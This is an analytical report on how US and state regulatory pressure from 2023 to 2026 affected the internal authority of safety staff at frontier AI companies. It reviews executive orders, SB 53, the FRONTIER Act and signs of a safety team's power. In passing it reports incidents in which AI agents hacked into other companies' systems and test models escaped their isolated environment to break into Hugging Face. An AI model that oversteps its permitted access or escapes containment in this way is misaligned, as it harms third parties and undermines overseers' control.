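# Regulatory pressure and the influence of safety teams at frontier AI companies, 2023–2026

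## Why might regulation change safety staff's influence?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known outside China are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. All five employ people to find and reduce the dangers of their models.

One hypothesis is that safety staff's influence rises and falls with the prospect of government regulation. On this view, they gained influence in 2023 and 2024, when binding US rules on frontier AI looked plausible, lost it in 2025, when the federal government turned against such rules, and perhaps regained some in 2026, when the pressure returned. Sociologists have found something similar in other industries, which gives the hypothesis some support. But it could be wrong in several ways. For example, a threat of regulation may strengthen a company's lawyers and lobbyists without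 giving its researchers more influence.

### Who the safety staff are

The word "safety" covers at least four jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These two groups overlap, and both can be called "technical safety researchers". Trust-and-safety staff deal with customers' misuse of the finished product, such as fraud or harassment, much like their counterparts at social media companies. Policy and compliance staff lobby governments, interpret laws and keep records showing that the company follows them.

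Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which links dangerous model abilities to required safeguards, focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Anthropic says the policy may meet some regulatory requirements but was not designed to be comprehensive. Preventing a catastrophe and satisfying a regulator are therefore partly separate tasks, and a company can hire heavily for one while neglecting the other.

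The hypothesis concerns safety staff's internal standing, meaning how far they can change what a company builds, when it releases it and what it spends. Standing is different from public visibility, because a team can publish widely read papers and still lose every argument about a launch date, and a small group unknown outside the company can hold up a release for a month. A team with standing may have gating authority, which is the power to delay or stop a training run or a release, but many teams can only advise.

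A company's legal structure does not determine how much influence its safety staff have either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. A single share belonging to the co-founders' company will carry 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, though not on the election of the trust's directors. Other employees will receive stock that carries votes only on certain questions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that the trust looks like a good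 governance body, not an AI safety body. These arrangements determine who picks the directors, but whether a tester's warning delays a launch depends on what executives want from their testers, which regulation might change.

### From a threat of rules to a delayed launch

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain of four steps:

1. A credible threat of rules raises the cost that a company expects from an accident or a violation.
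2. Executives therefore need people who can foresee risks and document them.
3. Those people gain budget, access to unreleased models and a voice in releases.
4. Decisions change. The company postpones a launch, adds a safeguard or drops a project.

A little arithmetic helps with the start of the chain. Let *p* be the chance of a serious accident in a given year and *L* the loss that the company would suffer in any case, through lost customers, lawsuits and damage to its name. Let *r* be the chance that a binding rule is in force by then, *q* the chance that a regulator catches and punishes the company after an accident, and *F* the penalty. The expected cost is

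*p* × (*L* + *r* × *q* × *F*).

In an invented example where *p* is 2%, *L* is $500 million, *F* is $1 billion, and *r* and *q* are each 50%, the expected cost is $15 million. The safety team asks for two more weeks of testing, which would halve the chance of an accident and so is worth $7.5 million to the company. If the delay costs $6 million, the executives should agree to it. If they then learn that the rule has only a 10% chance of passing, the testing is worth $5.5 million, which is less than the delay costs, and the launch goes ahead on schedule.

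Executives probably don't do this calculation explicitly, and nobody knows the true values. Still, the example shows how a change in the political climate could alter a company's decision even if the model and its danger stayed the same. The effect may be modest, though. With no prospect of any rule, the testing would still be worth $5 million, because most of its value comes from *L*, which has little to do with new regulation. Unless the penalty is very large, the threat of regulation changes only close decisions. If executives believe that the rule will never pass, or that nobody will enforce it, the threat has no effect.

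Even if the threat is credible, executives may not turn to researchers, because they have other ways to reduce the expected cost. Researchers work on *p*, while lawyers work on *q* and *F* by documenting a programme of good-faith effort, which makes punishment less likely and lighter. Lobbyists work on *r* or on the wording of the rule. In the example, a compliance programme that halved *q* would save $2.5 million a year, and a lobbying campaign that cut *r* from one half to one tenth would save $4 million. Neither would delay a launch or make the model safer.

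AI companies seem to think along these lines. Maria Curi (2026), in the Axios report *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, found that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were focusing on shaping the rules in their favour instead of simply resisting them. That is work for policy staff, and vague rules increase the demand for it. *Constructing the Content and Meaning of Law and Compliance* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that, in general, the more complex and ambiguous legal rules become, the more lawyers and other intermediaries can influence what compliance means.

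Even when a company wants safety researchers, it can hire them and still keep them away from its decisions. A team may get a larger budget but see a new model only days before its release, or write a careful risk assessment for a meeting that it does not attend. Researchers who have early access and attend the meetings may still be overruled, or they may appear to win a delay that the company needed anyway because the product wasn't ready. Outsiders will have trouble telling such a delay from one that the researchers caused.

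### What employers did under unclear law

American employers faced three new laws in the early 1970s. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required them to prevent injuries and illness, a 1972 act strengthened enforcement of the ban on discrimination, and a 1974 act regulated pensions and other benefits. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) tracked 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia from 1955 to 1985. Many opened new departments, although none of the laws required it. From the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, the share with a personnel office doubled to 70%, and the share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30%. No employer in the sample had an equal-opportunity office or officer before 1968, but 40% did by the mid-1980s.

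Dobbin and Sutton attribute this largely to vague laws. Congress had banned discrimination without defining it. Safety regulators set exposure limits for hundreds of toxins and left each factory to work out how to meet them. Courts kept changing their rulings on which hiring practices were legal. Executives concluded that they needed in-house experts to keep up, and the experts encouraged this belief, exaggerating the risk of lawsuits to win resources. As a check, Dobbin and Sutton also looked at labour relations offices, which dealt with unions and had no landmark law to respond to in those years, and found no general rise in these offices.

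The closest parallel to the AI hypothesis is a 1978 study that Dobbin and Sutton quote. Safety personnel at a broad range of firms agreed that the 1970 act had raised their status and credibility, and the study found that companies had come to see them as "necessary defenders against costly and embarrassing mistakes". Their accounts call for some caution because they were describing their own importance. But they described the middle of the chain, in which a law made accidents more expensive and the people who could prevent them gained status.

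The timing fits less well. Personnel, benefits and equal-opportunity offices spread faster after the new laws, as expected. But health and safety offices, the closest equivalent of an AI safety team, spread significantly faster only after 1980, when President Reagan was cutting back inspections and enforcement. The spread of the other offices did not slow then either. Dobbin and Sutton attribute this to middle managers, who had stopped presenting the offices as protection against the law and now presented them as good business. For instance, when regulators lowered the permitted level of cotton dust in 1978, the textile industry fought the rule, but managers at one company automated their plant to reduce the dust and won over the executives by documenting the productivity gain.

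For AI companies, this yields two predictions about 2025. If the standing of safety staff depends on the threat of enforcement, it should have fallen when the federal threat receded. If researchers had by then convinced executives that testing makes models more reliable and easier to sell, safety staff should have kept their standing. The parallel is limited because Reagan weakened the enforcement of existing statutes, whereas much of what American AI companies feared in 2023 and 2024 was law that had not been passed. Managers in the 1970s also had about a decade to change how they justified their work.

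Another difficulty is that Dobbin and Sutton counted offices, which can be very small. They cite Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, who found that the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees.

### Compliance as a symbol

Edelman's own work examines how an employer can set up an office without changing its decisions. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, she argued that civil rights law set a general direction but never clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to decide for themselves what the term meant and how to measure compliance. Her book *Working Law* (2016) examines what followed in the courts. Dobbin's review, *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, retells the book's account of grievance procedures for harassment. Employers' lawyers kept citing these procedures as a defence. Judges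 at first mentioned them occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in two cases. After that, a judge could find that a procedure existed and overlook evidence of widespread harassment.

Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up determining what it means. The resulting measures are symbolic in that they display commitment whether or not they change anything. Dobbin grants that some do help, but they survive because they succeed in court, largely regardless of their effect on discrimination.

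An AI company could comply in the same way. It could publish a safety framework, issue a long report with every model, appoint a responsible officer, and still release each model on the day the product team had already chosen. Technical researchers would write much of the framework and the reports, and the company might even employ more of them, but they would have no more influence than before.

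Regulation has a lot of room to change safety staff's influence, because so much of AI governance consists of documents that the companies write. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls the laboratories' voluntary commitments the operative governance mechanism for the most capable systems. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Such a body might set demanding tests and give researchers a good deal to do, but it would also let the companies decide what counts as passing.

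Symbolic commitments do sometimes turn into real ones. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. These findings complicate the simple hypothesis that a bigger regulatory threat gives safety staff more influence. If they carry over to AI, frequent inspection may help a safety team more than an explicit threat of punishment, and a published framework will do least at the companies that most need one. Even so, Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace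 enforcement that deters.

### Other explanations

Other changes at AI companies in the same years could each have raised or lowered safety staff's influence independently of regulation. Competition gives executives a reason to cut testing short when a rival is about to release something better. So does the need for enough revenue to match a company's funding and spending commitments. Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's estimate, has raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. In a leadership conflict, a safety team can gain or lose influence along with the executive or director who protects it. Incidents frighten executives and customers whatever the law requires. Scarce talent gives bargaining power to employees who are hard to replace. Curi describes elite researchers, not all of them in safety, who have pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars and openly challenge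 company strategy.

Scarcity could also reverse cause and effect, with employees' influence leading companies to support regulation. Researchers and other employees at OpenAI told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. OpenAI, however, attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. If the employees are right, their influence came before the company's support for regulation, but an outsider who saw only that the two rose together could not distinguish this from regulation increasing staff's influence.

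## How did regulatory pressure change from 2023 to 2026?

Regulation of frontier AI in the United States seemed most likely in 2023 and 2024, but companies had to follow very few rules in those years. The first US state law on catastrophic risks from the largest models took effect in January 2026, after the federal government had tried during 2025 to prevent such laws. Both the prospect of regulation and actual rules could affect safety staff, so it matters for each measure whether it was binding, whom it covered and what it required.

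### Momentum: May 2023 to November 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers before release, guard the models against theft, share information about risks and publish reports on what the models could do. The promises were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Each company could decide who would test its models and whether a bad result would stop a launch. The companies meant to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force, so they evidently thought it might come.

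Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report to the Commerce Department. That threshold was probably higher than any model released by then had reached. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry. Companies had to report their training runs, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. These were the companies' own tests rather than the government's, and Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* carries a correction on this point.

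The order did not require a company to have a safety team, pass any test or ask permission to release a model. A company with a few testers and competent legal advice could have complied. Most of the order's text instructed federal agencies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order for AI and cloud companies.

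The Biden administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, inside the federal agency for technical standards, to evaluate advanced models. The institute had no power to demand access, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test new models before release.

The biggest threat came from California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down and name senior staff responsible for compliance. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. Most importantly, the bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. That would have given a worried tester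 a strong argument against a release, because overruling the tester would have risked a lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

### Retreat: January 2025 to March 2026

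Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order placed no duties on developers, but required agencies to review what they had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI.

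The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it continued testing models. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models. The only legal obligation that the federal government lifted from developers was the duty to report. The chance of a binding federal rule, *r* in the formula for a company's expected cost, fell much more than developers' existing obligations did.

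The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists this order among those promoting American leadership in AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House needed Congress. In March 2026 it proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for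 AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

Meanwhile two large states passed laws. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

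SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It does not ban the release of an unreasonably risky model or require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit. A company must write and follow its own safety framework, but the law can do little if that framework is too weak. The penalty is also small. If a company had a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident and a 50% chance of punishment after one, a single $1 million penalty would add only $10,000 to its expected yearly cost. Few executives would postpone a launch to avoid that cost, although several violations would cost more and the publicity might hurt more than the fine.

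New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so developers had 2026 to prepare.

In February 2026, the federal government began a fight with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The administration labelled the company a national security threat, as Goldman recounts, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. This was heavy government pressure, but it punished a company for keeping a restriction on its models. If such pressure had any effect on safety staff, it more likely weakened than strengthened them.

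### Renewed pressure: April to December 2026

Officials in Washington became more open to regulating AI after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit security flaws in software, in April 2026. By early May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was describing a possible order under which companies could release such models only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". Axios reported that officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

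At the same time, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and CAISI had little money for the work. In January, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it, an amount the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered inadequate.

The officials' concerns were also narrower than those of 2023. Goldman observed that they talked about cyberattacks and national security, and less about the existential dangers that had concerned the Biden administration. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a power grid creates work for cybersecurity testers, but it may not help alignment researchers at the same company.

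### The order of June 2026

In late May, Trump cancelled an AI executive order with stricter requirements than the one he later signed, saying that it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he cancelled it after David Sacks, his former AI czar, got involved. Sacks then secured a voluntary framework and a shorter testing period, although others in the talks wanted the framework to be mandatory. The signed order allows the government 30 days to test a model. The cancelled draft had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

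On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

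Under Trump's AI executive order, companies choose whether to give the government early access to their most advanced models, as the Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) correctly reported. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* makes access sound automatic, describing an order that gives the government access to these models 30 days before their public release.

Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warned that companies that chose to stay outside the framework could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. They advised developers to assess their models' hacking abilities internally and to consider whether they had enough staff with security clearances. Following this advice would create demand for safety testers, but only those who work on cybersecurity.

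According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in early July. The Center concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for model releases.

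OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government asked for the delay. The Center plausibly infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Either way, the pressure that changed the launch came from officials. Outsiders who saw only a postponed release could easily have credited OpenAI's safety team.

The administration finished its AI model evaluation framework in early August and kept it secret. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nobody outside that group can therefore check what the government expects of a company's testers.

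### The FRONTIER Act

Some members of Congress wanted a binding law. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a separate bill, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would demand more of bigger companies:

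- Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model, including any assessments of catastrophic risk, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework. They would hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it, and would regularly send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally.
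- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an organisation, licensed by the government, to judge at least every six months whether their framework and safeguards were adequate.

The last requirement goes well beyond SB 53, because a licensed assessor could judge a company's own rules too weak. However, under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that definition to defend taking a lot of risk.

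Some of the bill's provisions concern safety staff directly. The yearly audit would have to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework, whereas SB 1047 would have required companies only to name such people. The licensed assessors would have access to a company's personnel as well as its records, so a researcher whose company had not acted on a warning might be able to repeat it to someone with the power to act. If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

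The penalties would also be larger, at up to $1 million for most violations. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The September accord and the midterms

By September, with elections six weeks away, the companies' own accidents had added to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

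On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor should independently check the same things. An independent board committee should receive reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls.

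On paper, the accord gives safety staff far more than Biden's order did. The text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) refers to companies that "empower an internal team", and the board committee would let safety staff report problems above the chief executive. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its enforcement was unclear on the day of the signing, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The text allows for later laws, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

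The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could compel companies to act, which the accord could not. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena sets no safety standard, and the work of answering one probably falls first to lawyers. But the FTC's power to act against deceptive business practices could give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might be breaking existing law.

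Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which raised the chance of a federal law without making one likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing, though the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

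### Federal, state and foreign pressure compared

The federal retreat never left the companies unregulated, because state and European rules arrived while it was under way.

| Period | Federal | State | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, May 2023 to November 2024 | Voluntary commitments; binding duty to report on very large training runs | SB 1047 passes the legislature but the governor vetoes it | EU adopts its AI Act; duties for makers of general-purpose models are still to come |
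| Retreat, January 2025 to March 2026 | Reporting duty ends; voluntary testing continues; White House and allies try to block state laws | SB 53 binding from January 2026; RAISE Act signed | EU duties for general-purpose models binding from August 2025 |
| Renewed pressure, April to December 2026 | Voluntary early access and September accord; reported export controls on Anthropic's models; binding FTC subpoenas; FRONTIER Act proposed | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act due in January 2027 | EU can enforce its duties with fines from August 2026 |

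## How can outsiders judge a safety team's authority?

Outsiders rarely learn who asked for a launch delay, so they have to infer a safety team's authority from other signs: who can stop a release, whom the team reports to, how much computing power and testing time it gets, what it may publish, its size, who leaves, and what the company's safety framework promises. A sign is good evidence only if it would look different at a company that ignored its safety staff, and several of these would often look the same at both kinds of company.

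### Who can stop a release

Gating authority, the power to block a launch, is the closest indicator of a safety team's actual standing. A case in which safety staff stopped a launch that executives wanted would nearly settle the question. Companies seldom publish such cases, so outsiders mostly see the formal rules. These can overstate the authority of a team that never uses its formal powers, or understate that of a team that has none but gets its way because the chief executive trusts it.

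OpenAI's rules give its safety staff an advisory role. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets out this process:

1. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon.
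3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.
5. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse them.

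The chief executive or the designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. They can decide without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, cannot "filibuster". The group only advises on launches, but it can decide some other matters itself, such as whether the framework covers a model when that is in doubt. This matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole process.

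Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced rare evidence of how much authority a safety body has in practice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, quotes the testimony but notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers. The group also found no sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. Kolter's testimony is strong evidence that the committee can delay a launch, but weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence, because it is unclear whether the committee was acting on their warnings.

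Staff can also pass up a chance to stop something. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". By that account nobody overruled the responders, so outsiders can't judge their authority from the fact that the test continued.

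### Rank, computing power and time

The reporting line determines who hears a warning first, and often who decides on the pay and promotion of the person who gave it. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can at least raise disagreements with them directly. But a reporting line is weak evidence on its own, because an organisation chart leaves out personal trust and the one outsiders see may be out of date. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that the Safety Advisory Group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months, a change OpenAI had not announced.

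Computing power is harder to fake, because a company that gives it to safety researchers cannot also use it to train or sell a product. But outsiders almost never see the real figures. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to one safety team, but Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got it. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. A fifth of this year's computing power would be 2% of the total after a tenfold expansion.

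A company can also spend on safety without giving its safety researchers control of the resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring of its models would add about 20% in computing overhead. An overhead that large suggests that executives took the danger seriously, but researchers cannot divert the monitoring system's computing power to their own experiments. An audited figure for the share of computing power that researchers do control would be among the best evidence available of their authority.

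Testing time limits what staff can find before a launch. Obsolete recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, who then led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. That is possible, since software can run tests in a day that once took people weeks. But working out what a strange result means still takes people and time, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum period for this work. A short test is moderate evidence that a safety team has little authority. The evidence is stronger if the testers complain, or if they receive the final model only just before its release.

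### Publications and headcount

Freedom to publish shows whether staff can tell outsiders things their employer would rather keep quiet. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for highly capable AI and left in October 2024, had run into problems there over research he wanted to publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. According to TechBriefly (2026), an employee who left OpenAI later described in a farewell message a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity".

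Complaints like these are decent evidence of a constraint. A long list of publications doesn't show much about a safety team's influence, because safety papers are also good advertising. A lack of publications is ambiguous too, since a company may have sound reasons to withhold information such as the details of a test on biological weapons.

Headcount measures how much work a team can do, but "safety" covers several jobs, so the count can rise without any new alignment researchers. A company can also close a team without losing anyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved all seven members to other teams. Headcount is useful mainly when someone has applied the same definition of safety staff for several years, and even then a large team may have no say in launches.

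### Departures and base rates

Departures get the most press coverage of these signs, but they are easy to misread. A researcher may quit because executives have stopped listening, because a rival offered far more money, or because people in technology change jobs often. A resignation is better evidence when the person gives a reason, although that is still one side's account of a dispute.

To interpret departures, an outsider needs a base rate, the share of comparable staff who leave in an ordinary year. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what humans can. If a fifth of such staff normally left each year, about four of the 30 would have gone in eight months. Even at a normal rate of 40%, only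 about eight would have gone. If Kokotajlo's count is right, about 14 did, so something unusual was happening. The count doesn't show whether they left because they had lost influence, had better offers or were following friends, and some may have taken other jobs inside OpenAI.

A single resignation carries much less information. Suppose a head of safety who has lost influence has a one-in-two chance of leaving within a year, and one who has kept it has a one-in-three chance. An outsider who thought the two cases equally likely should raise the probability of lost influence from 50% to 60% after a resignation. These figures are invented. AI companies don't publish turnover by team, so the best available substitute is to check who else left the same company in the same months.

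### Scoring the documents

The text of a safety framework is good evidence of formal powers and promises, but a company may have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain objects that the newer document is weaker and leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Yet it is the newer document that OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under SB 53. If the objection is right, the law does little to protect the group's role.

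Two outside organisations have tried to score companies. One is SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

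The gap was widest in governance, the part that bears most on safety staff's authority. The best practices combined scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies could fix these problems without new science, and could name a decision-maker immediately.

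The other effort, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. No company did better than C+ overall. The five American companies received these grades:

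| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |

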